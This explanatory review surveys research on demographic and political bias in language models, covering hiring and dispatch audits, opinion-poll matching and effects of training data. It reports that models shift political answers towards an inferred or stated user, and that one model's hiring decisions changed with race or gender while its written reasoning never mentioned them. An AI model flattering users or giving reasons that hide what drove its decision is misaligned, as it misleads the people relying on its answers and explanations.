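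The models also rated how harmful the associations were. Their ratings generally matched those of the human raters, but were lower for stereotypes about age, religion and income and slightly higher for stereotypes about gender. This fits the suspicion that developers have concentrated on gender in post-training. Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

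The researchers think the stereotypes common to many models probably come from shared pretraining data and similar post-training, and the local ones plausibly come from text in the language concerned, but they tested neither idea. Their measure compares a model's characters only with its other characters, so it cannot show whether an association is stronger or weaker than in the corpus. All but one of the researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so gains if standard tests look inadequate. They have released the stories, ratings and code so others can check the results.

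### Police dispatch and ambiguous calls

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on transcripts of invented emergency calls. Each model had to assign every call a priority level from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response).

Each of the 15 calls had two versions. In the calls about religion, only one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the calls about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no description. In the calls about gender, a person was a woman in one version and a man in the other. The researchers ran every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

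Six of the 15 calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. In these, the cue shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. In the other nine, which included a bag left in a subway station and a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 levels, about 14 times as large. A model's average rating moved by half a level or more in 34 cases, all from these nine calls.

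This is probably because the instructions reserved level 4 for crimes in progress and violent suspects. A stabbing in progress clearly fits that definition, so an association with the suspect's race or religion is unlikely to change the rating. A man who stands near a monument for half an hour could reasonably get several different levels, and even a weak association may determine which one the model picks. A request for a story about a doctor also has many reasonable answers. A model that looks unbiased in clear-cut cases can therefore still treat people differently in borderline ones.

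This explanation needs more testing. The calls with an obvious answer were also the violent ones, so the audit cannot fully separate the effect of clarity from that of violence. The audit also used only 15 scripts. The 30 runs used each of ten variants of the opening and closing phrases three times, with settings that remove most randomness, so they are not 30 independent observations. The results are therefore probably less statistically significant than reported.

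The gaps did not consistently follow stereotypes. In English, the average priority rose by 0.39 levels when the man who left the bag appeared to be Muslim, but it fell by 0.23 when the man near the monument did, mainly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered that second call's priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. English calls about being followed home got a priority 0.27 levels higher if the caller was a woman and 0.22 levels lower if the pursuer was described as Black.

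The drop for a Black suspect could be an overcorrection from post-training, but Guey and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data. In Mandarin, gender gaps were about twice as large as in English, and race gaps were about half as large.

### Messages written for a particular audience

A model can also stereotype the reader. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages for or against fossil fuels, aimed at men or women in one of four age groups. To compare how forceful the messages were, Islam added up three features of the wording:

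index = (H − L)/(H + L) + (C − U)/(C + U) + 0.1 × number of commands

H and L are the numbers of verbs that suggest high and low agency, C is the number of words that express certainty, such as "must", and U is the number of words that hedge, such as "might". A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, two words that express certainty, two hedges and one command scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.6.

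Messages for men scored higher on the index than messages for women, while score differences between age groups varied by model. Messages for women and older people more often used warm, caring language and traditional themes. The index describes wording, not how well a message persuades, and a forceful message may persuade fewer people than a gentle one. Some difference is also unsurprising when the user has asked for a message tailored to women. The audit is still useful because it shows what wording the models produce to appeal to women.

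In Islam's study, the gaps grew when the prompt also included a theme and a region. In the dispatch audit, by contrast, the gap disappeared when added details determined the answer. A theme such as patriotism does not determine how to address a woman, and it probably gives the model more associations to draw on. Extra detail therefore reduces bias only if it narrows the range of reasonable answers.

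### Hiring audits that favour men or white applicants

Hiring is the most heavily audited task, and audits have found bias in both directions. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), the largest forced-choice test, gave six small open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, the model had to invite either Mr. X or Ms. X, who were equally qualified, to an interview. Most models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs, but the results varied widely. Ministral chose the woman 1.4 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 41 percent and Gemma 2 87.3 percent.

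The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for half of the jobs. As with the stories about occupations, a balanced total can still hide a stereotyped distribution, and the models mostly picked women for lower-paid jobs. Jobs for which Llama 3.1 picked women paid about 9 percent less than those for which it picked men; for Ministral, the gap was about 57 percent. Llama 3, an earlier model, picked women for better-paid jobs.

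*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) also found an advantage for men in salary estimates. The audit used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

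These versions also differed in wording, however, with phrases such as "people manager" in the women's résumés and "technical lead" in the men's. For 300 of the résumés, the researchers swapped the names and the phrases separately. Masculine phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, by 1.2 to 2 percent. Much of the gap therefore comes from the phrasing, which could still disadvantage women if real résumés differ in the same way.

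The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Assertive wording in the advertisement lowered women's scores, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every difference points the same way. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of applicants who were not white, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. The effects came mainly from stating the applicant's group explicitly, so they may be smaller for résumés that only imply the group through a name.

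### Hiring audits that favour women or Black applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a field experiment in which economists sent matched applications to large American employers. They gave 14 models real advertisements for entry-level jobs, along with pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether they would offer each applicant a telephone interview. Each model was tested on 24,024 pairs for race, and 13 of the models completed a gender test with twice as many pairs.

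| Model | Released | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
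| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white applicants and the only one that significantly favoured men. Its race gap was slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that Gao and colleagues cite for human recruiters. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants, and the other four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but the older generation consists only of GPT-3.5, which answered yes for 91 percent of applicants.

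Most of these gaps are small because the name rarely changed the decision. GPT-3.5 treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white applicant in 953 of these and the Black applicant in 443, and the difference of 510 is 2.12 percent of all pairs. This resembles the dispatch result because a name can change only a close decision, but the audit did not measure how close each decision was.

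Models also favoured women in a Japanese setting. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) had five models score pairs of résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The résumés with female names scored higher by 0.22 standard deviations of the within-pair difference. The effect was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the difference for Llama 3.3 70B was not significant.

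### Why the hiring audits disagree

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Given the same prompt and profiles, some models in the table favoured opposite groups. Recent audits don't necessarily test recent models. The salary audit appeared in November 2026 but used models as old as GPT-3.5.

Bias also varies by task. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Sorokovikova and others compared three tasks and found that bias was strongest in salary negotiation advice and negligible in answers to benchmark questions.

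Other conflicts come from the cues used to signal a person's demographic group. GPT-4o-mini favoured women when it selected applicants for interviews but gave men higher salaries. When Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns, the salary gap disappeared. Men's estimates were then 0.41 percent lower than women's in the ordinary recruiter's role, a difference that could be due to chance. For this model, the apparent conflict came mostly from phrases such as "technical lead".

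Instructions can change the result even more. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to take on a disagreeable personality, it chose women 11 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent when they told it to be very open to new experiences. The forced choice probably explains part of this difference, since a small change in probability can reverse the answer for many jobs.

Adding realistic detail to a prompt can also produce bias that a simpler test would miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models résumés with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap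 rose from 2 to 11 points. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

The gap stayed about the same after the researchers removed phrases that might have caused it, such as the praise in Meta's description for people "from all backgrounds". Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in this setting, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants. Every prompt still contained an instruction against bias, which may have affected the direction of the gap.

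In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's race or gender, but neither appeared in its written reasoning for any of them. A recruiter who read only that reasoning could not tell that race or gender had affected the decision.

### Whether audits can trace a gap to training data

A paired audit can show that a name changed a decision but not why the model responds to that name, because the same gap could come from the corpus, from raters or from written guidelines. The table shows what each study can establish about the cause.

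| Study | Evidence about the cause | Can it attribute the result to training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Shieh and colleagues | Compared stories with census figures, not with a corpus | No |
| *StereoTales* | Found similar stereotypes in models from different developers | No, but a shared source is plausible |
| Guey and colleagues | Changed cues in the calls | No |
| Islam | Changed the audience and the context | No |
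| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Found that words in the advertisements predicted Llama 3.1's choices, partly in line with human stereotypes | No, only a resemblance |
| Keita and colleagues | Separated names from descriptive phrases in the résumé | No |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Changed the advertisement and removed the demographic label | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Compared finished models of different ages | No, and their explanation, changes in post-training, is also untested |
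| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Changed the names | No |
| Karvonen and Marks | Changed the model's internal representation of race and gender | No, but it locates part of the process |

Karvonen and Marks came closest to identifying a cause inside the model. In four open models, they found the directions in the internal numbers that separate Black from white applicants and men from women, then moved the model's representation of every applicant to the midpoint along both directions. After this change, the hiring gaps between groups were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The decisions therefore depended on how the models represented race and gender, but the experiment cannot show which stage of training connected those representations to hiring.

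In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that can show whether a gap comes from training data, though for a medical task. They trained nine small models from scratch, using three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three corpora. One corpus was medical literature, and the other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, were general text. Each model was trained on 89 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

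The researchers then gave the models cases of patients in pain, with and without a stated ethnicity, gender or age, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various drugs. For each group, they counted the drugs that became significantly more likely and subtracted the number that became significantly less likely.

Models trained on the medical corpus tended to make painkillers more likely for Black and Asian patients than for patients of unstated ethnicity, while models trained on general text tended to make them less likely. But for elderly patients, the medical corpus led to fewer opioids and general text led to more pain relief. The corpus is the most likely reason for these differences, because the models had the same designs and were trained on the same amount of text.

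Model design also had an influence. The Llama model trained on FineWeb made opioids more likely for every ethnic group except Asian patients, contrary to the usual pattern for general text. The researchers do not know why the design mattered. They also seem to have trained each combination of design and training data only once, so some of the variation could be chance. With fewer than 180 million parameters and no post-training, these models differ greatly from the assistants that might screen a job applicant.

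## Whose opinions and whose style the answers resemble

A model can treat every group it writes about alike and still give answers that resemble one group's. It may give everyone the answers that group would give, or it may infer each user's group and adapt its answers. A single answer doesn't show which is happening, so researchers have to vary the information the model has about the user.

### How to measure the match

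Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's American polls. The polls asked thousands of people about topics such as guns, religion and privacy, and recorded their demographics. The researchers give a model each question with lettered answers and measure the probability it assigns to each letter. They exclude the option to refuse, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100 percent, and compare them with the shares of a group's respondents who chose each answer.

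The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving every answer by one step, such as from "support" to "oppose", counts as 1. When the answers have an order, the distance equals the sum of the gaps between the two running totals. The score for a set of questions is

match = average over questions of [1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)]

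A match of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that they are as far apart as possible.

Suppose a poll asks whether the retirement age should rise. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Match with office workers | Match with builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Builders | 5% | 15% | 35% | 45% | | |
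| Model A | 20% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Model B, always "support" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Model C, random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Model A's running totals are 20, 80 and 95 percent, and the office workers' are 30, 70 and 90. The gaps of 10, 10 and 5 points add up to a distance of 0.25, so the match is 1 − 0.25/3, or 0.92.

Model B always gives the office workers' most popular answer, yet it matches them less well than Model C, which picks at random. This is because office workers disagree with one another, and the measure penalises a model whose answers don't vary. Model C also seems closer to office workers than to builders, but only because the office workers' answers are more evenly spread.

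### Opinions before and after post-training

OpinionQA tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Most models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the polls was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to people who were liberal, well-off and well educated. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

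One of OpenAI's post-trained models, text-davinci-003, behaved much like Model B. It typically put more than 99 percent of the probability on a single answer. It did this for approval of Joe Biden, although no large group of liberals is that unanimous. Its lean also varied by topic, and on religion it was closer to conservatives. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group brought their answers only modestly closer to that group's, and they still matched some groups better than others.

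The base models' resemblance to poorer and more moderate people may be an illusion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found that models tend to favour particular letters or positions in the list of answers. When the answers were shuffled to correct for this, the models' choices were close to random. The models then seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, as Model C does. Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the answers and found that their results held, but a model that answers at random would pass that check too.

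Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided the problem by having models answer in free text instead of choosing letters. They used an interview format to ask three base models and their post-trained versions 59 Pew questions about economics. The models answered either as an unspecified participant or as a member of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another model then sorted the answers into the poll's categories. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model directly what share of people would choose each answer.

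| Average distance from people's answers (lower is closer) | Interview, base | Interview, post-trained | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| OLMo 3 32B (post-trained version: 3.1) | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

An equal split between the four answers would have a distance of 0.582. In the interviews, all three base models had a smaller average distance than that, and two of the post-trained models had a larger one. The base models' answers therefore contain information about opinion, though the evidence is weaker on a second measure that ignores the order of the answers. On that measure, the base models beat the equal split in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

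The post-trained models were generally better at estimating the distribution directly, so they seem to have learned how much people disagree without reproducing that disagreement in their own answers. This fits the "preference collapse" that Xiao and colleagues derived from the reward formula. The post-trained models also made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are among people, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent. A post-trained model answering as a Republican is therefore likely to exaggerate how Republicans differ from other groups. The results cover only economic questions, and the poll dates from 2019, several years before the models' training data ends.

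### Newer assistants and other countries

Newer assistants also lean left, as the 2022 ones did. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used the same distance measure. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that divide the parties most.

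Other traits have received less attention. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares openly released models with human annotators instead of poll respondents. All the base models and most of the post-trained ones matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap between white and Black annotators was smaller for post-trained models (0.047) than for base models (0.089). The post-trained models also matched people with degrees better than people with less education.

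Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most post-trained models were closest to the youngest. The base model result is some evidence against the idea that a base model's answers resemble those of whoever wrote most of its text, at least if those writers were nearly as young as Reddit's users.

A model can also predict some groups' opinions more accurately than others' without expressing those opinions in its own answers. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), researchers trained six models to predict which policy proposals individual Brazilians would prefer. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. The training data may contain too little text by the other groups, or those groups' preferences may be harder to predict.

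The evidence on differences between countries is older. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that earlier work found models align more closely with Western values. One study it cites, by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, compared a model's answers with polls from many countries. By default, the answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of its speakers. Telling the model to consider a particular country's perspective did bring the answers closer to opinions in that country, but sometimes by relying on stereotypes.

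### Whether poll answers predict ordinary use

*IssueBench* (2025) objects that most earlier tests of political bias use multiple-choice questionnaires, which few people send to a chatbot. It uses realistic requests for help with writing instead.

The wording of a question can also change which side a model supports. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the model's position in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven openly released models and 4.2 percent for three closed models, though the closed models varied widely. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku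 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent.

These shifts are systematic. On a five-point scale, loaded terms moved the average answer 0.74 points towards the side that uses them, and loaded premises (assumptions inside the question, such as that immigration strains public services) moved it 1.14 points. Part of the larger shift may come from models agreeing with the premise rather than changing their position on policy.

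The same study also collected open-text answers from the models, and the results partly support the use of polls. Both kinds of framing shifted the answers in both formats. For the seven open models, the multiple-choice and open-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases. So a poll is a rough guide to what a model writes when someone asks for its position, but it will fairly often be wrong about any single issue.

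*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models' writing about propositions on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. When the request took no side, OpenAI's GPT model mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the issues. On 50 issues, Grok mostly wrote text that only supported the proposition, as DeepSeek did on 38 and Claude on 21. The propositions point in different political directions, so Grok's result suggests that it tends to agree with whatever is proposed more than it leans left or right. When asked for a supportive text, the models wrote one 83 to 93 percent of the time. A user's instructions probably affect such a text more than the model's default opinion does.

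### Adapting to the user

Törnberg and Schimmel repeated 500 of the most partisan questions, adding one sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the user identified as a Republican, all six models moved to the Republican side overall, so their usual lean is a default that a few words can override. But the wording was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model could take as a request to answer like a Republican. That would make the shift look more like flattery than it is.

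Törnberg and Schimmel argue that even the models' default lean is partly an adaptation to an imagined user. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on 30 very partisan questions. When the questioner's identity wasn't stated, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. When asked who the questioner probably was, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies.

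This is suggestive, but a model's description of its user may not reflect what produced its answer. Introducing the user as a university researcher barely changed the results, which could mean that the models already assumed a researcher was asking or that they ignored the introduction. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for a Republican user, which the researchers treat as a sign of adaptation. But there are only six models, and those that start further left have more room to move right.

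A user's politics affects the answers far more than the user's demographics do. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models short biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by up to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6. In the open models, ideology accounted for 12 to 37 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and no other trait accounted for more than 2 percent. The models seem to follow a stated opinion much more readily than they infer one from the user's race or age.

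Models have default assumptions about who is writing to them. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions without demographic clues and asked for the writer's gender, race, income level, location and education. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models mostly guessed that the writer was male, white, urban, well-off and well educated. Some exceptions followed stereotypes. For example, one model guessed that a woman had written a question about what to know before a cruise, on the grounds that women plan ahead.

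The researchers told the models to infer these traits and offered only two values for each, such as Black or white. The test therefore shows what a model guesses when asked, and a model may not make such guesses in ordinary use. The default profile resembles, in income and education, the group whose opinions OpenAI's post-trained models matched in OpinionQA, but nobody has shown that one causes the other.

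### Changing the text to change the views

Two projects have continued a model's pretraining on text with a known political slant. In the earlier one, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained separate copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. They then measured each copy's agreement with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that scores economic and social views separately, each from −10 to 10.

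Training on left-wingText generally moved the models to the left, and right-wing text to the right. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news by 0.64, which suggests that the kind of writing matters as well as its politics. The Political Compass has the same weaknesses as other questionnaires, but every copy answered the same questions, so wording cannot explain the differences between them.

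Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested a different kind of slant in a larger experiment. They first searched CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the corpus's Chinese text, shared long runs of words with such news, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 percent.

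Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text probably reaches the corpus through people and websites that copy it. A demographic count of authors would record whoever reposted a government script as its author.

The researchers then further pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 documents from one of three sets: government-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. Every version received the same post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had the same effect to a lesser degree.

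When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web text answered that it was. The model trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the scripting has an effect beyond that of the topic and the language.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same difference between languages in commercial chatbots. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants judged which answer was more favourable to China's government. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. OpenAI is an American company, so Chinese regulation of the developer cannot explain the gap.

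The last audit covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in its main language than in English. This is a correlation, and text in a country's own language might favour its government for reasons unrelated to press freedom. The models tested are also old, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the audits with current models and report on a companion website that the main patterns held.

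A small amount of post-training text can shift a model's answers on many topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions, written from either a right-wing or a left-wing position. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on topics that the examples never mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment. Putting a few of the same examples in the prompt caused a smaller shift in the same direction.

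Training on examples unrelated to politics can also make a model's political answers more extreme. After another version was trained on 100 answers about music that favoured country songs, its extremity score on questions that invite extreme right-wing views rose from 0.09 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may have learned which tastes and opinions go together in people, so training it on text that resembles one kind of person also shifts its answers towards that person's politics. But the version trained on right-wing economics also became more extreme on questions that invite left-wing views, from 0.11 to 0.31, so some of the effect may be a general loss of caution.

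These experiments are good evidence that the views in the training text affect the views in the answers. They are much weaker evidence about demographics, because the researchers sorted the text by its politics, its publisher or the taste in music it expressed, not by who wrote it. Women and men, or young and old people, disagree on average about some issues, but each group contains the full range of opinion. A test of demographics would have to vary only the authors' gender, race or age, while keeping the topic and outlet the same. It would also have to check whether any shift was larger than the authors' stated politics would predict.

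### Default style and other kinds of English

Assistants write in a recognisable style that is based on standard American English and often uses words such as "delve". In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The replies kept features of standard American English far more often than features of the eight non-standard varieties, which included Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and African American English. The models almost always replied to messages with British spelling in American spelling.

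The training corpus is a plausible cause. Features of Indian and Nigerian English, which have many speakers, appeared in the replies more often than features of Jamaican English, which has fewer. African American English is also rare in corpora such as C4. But the link with speaker numbers is a correlation across a handful of varieties, and post-training may also contribute because it rewards a formal, standard style.

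Copying the user's dialect might not improve the replies. Native speakers rated replies to non-standard varieties as more stereotyping, demeaning and condescending than replies to standard ones. When Fleisig and colleagues told the models to imitate the user's style, the replies showed less understanding of the message and were especially prone to stereotypes. This would be expected if the models had learned the dialects from caricatures like those Deas and colleagues found in C4. The models Fleisig and colleagues tested are old, and newer assistants may do better.

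An AI's default style can also spread to its users. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with and without an AI that suggested how to continue. The AI tended to suggest American answers, such as pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival.

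The Indian participants accepted more of the suggestions than the Americans did but saved less effort, partly because they more often had to edit what they had accepted. Their writing also became more like the Americans', and not only in vocabulary. Their descriptions of Indian food and festivals lost some of the detail that an insider would include. Because the researchers controlled who received suggestions, this is experimental evidence that an assistant's default style changes what people write, but it does not show where that style came from. If enough people publish text like this, the default style will make up a larger share of future corpora.

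### Replies to wording associated with women

The Cornell suggestions pulled writers from different places towards one style, but a model can also give users different styles depending on how they write. Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested this at Johns Hopkins University in *It's How You Ask*, using 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two versions, one with features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we", and one that was more direct and used "I".

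Four models (GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model) then answered both versions. The replies to the wording associated with women generally used simpler, less formal language. The differences were clearest for emails and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. The paper's abstract also describes these replies as shorter, but that difference was less consistent. For example, GPT-4 wrote shorter emails but not shorter job applications.

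To test whether the models were simply mirroring the user's style, Van Koevering and Field measured how well the complexity of a request predicted the complexity of GPT-4's reply. It explained at most 34 percent of the variation, and usually much less. In an interview for *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), Van Koevering summarised this by saying that mirroring accounted for "a third or less" of the effect.

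The analysis does not fully support that summary. The 34 percent refers to differences among all the replies, most of which come from the task and from chance. It doesn't measure how much of the gap between the two versions comes from mirroring, and that share could be larger or smaller. A better argument against simple mirroring is that the replies to both versions were equally polite, even though the requests with wording associated with women contained at least seven times as many polite expressions as the others.

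Part of the gap may also come from how the models interpreted the request. In the paper's example, "Compose an email" produced only an email, while "Let's compose an email together" produced a reply that opened with an offer to help. If the measures included such openings, some of the lost formality was in the opening rather than in the email itself.

Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. The name had virtually no effect on the reply, while the wording had about the same effect as before. A classifier given the small Llama model's internal numbers identified the wording 98.8 percent of the time and the gender of the name 71.7 percent of the time, so those numbers contained some information about the name's gender even though it barely affected the reply.

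The models were therefore responding to writing style, so a man who writes "maybe we could" would presumably get the same plainer email. Women would still get more of these replies if they write this way more often. The experiment cannot show how large that difference is in practice, because the rewritten requests contained far more of these features than most real ones do. In WildChat, the source of the requests, about 5 percent of full sentences contained a hedge such as "maybe", and fewer than 1 percent ended in a question such as "isn't it?".

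## Whether the demographics of raters and engineers show in the model

The other common explanation for a model's skews is that the people who build and train it come mostly from a few groups and overlook bias against everyone else. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, often makes this argument. The expert interviewed for its *How AI reinforces gender bias and what we can do about it* (2025) recommended more representative training data and more diverse development teams. In a mid-2026 statement, *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, the agency said that AI's designers do not represent the people AI serves and that this gap "is compounding the problem". According to Open Magazine's *AI Isn’t Neutral* (2026), the agency reasons that diverse teams are more likely to catch a bias at the design stage, before it reaches millions of users.

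The UN Development Programme's *AI, gender bias and development* (2025) takes the more careful position that people in a more diverse industry are more likely to notice and question biases. It does not assume that women build fairer systems or that men obstruct them.

A team's demographics can affect a chatbot's answers only if people from different groups act differently and that difference survives into the finished model. For example, a woman on the team might notice that the doctor in every story is a man. Women who work as raters might mark down an answer that men would accept. A team with Nigerian members might test the model on Nigerian English. It also matters whether anyone checks at all. According to UN Women, only 51 percent of marketers have a person test AI-generated material before release.

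The agency supports its case with a study of 133 AI systems, 44 percent of which showed gender bias. That is evidence that bias is common, but showing that the teams caused it would require comparing the work of mixed and uniform teams. The same statement also attributes stereotyped outputs to data, calling them the predictable result of training on decades of unequal representation.

### Women's share of the AI workforce

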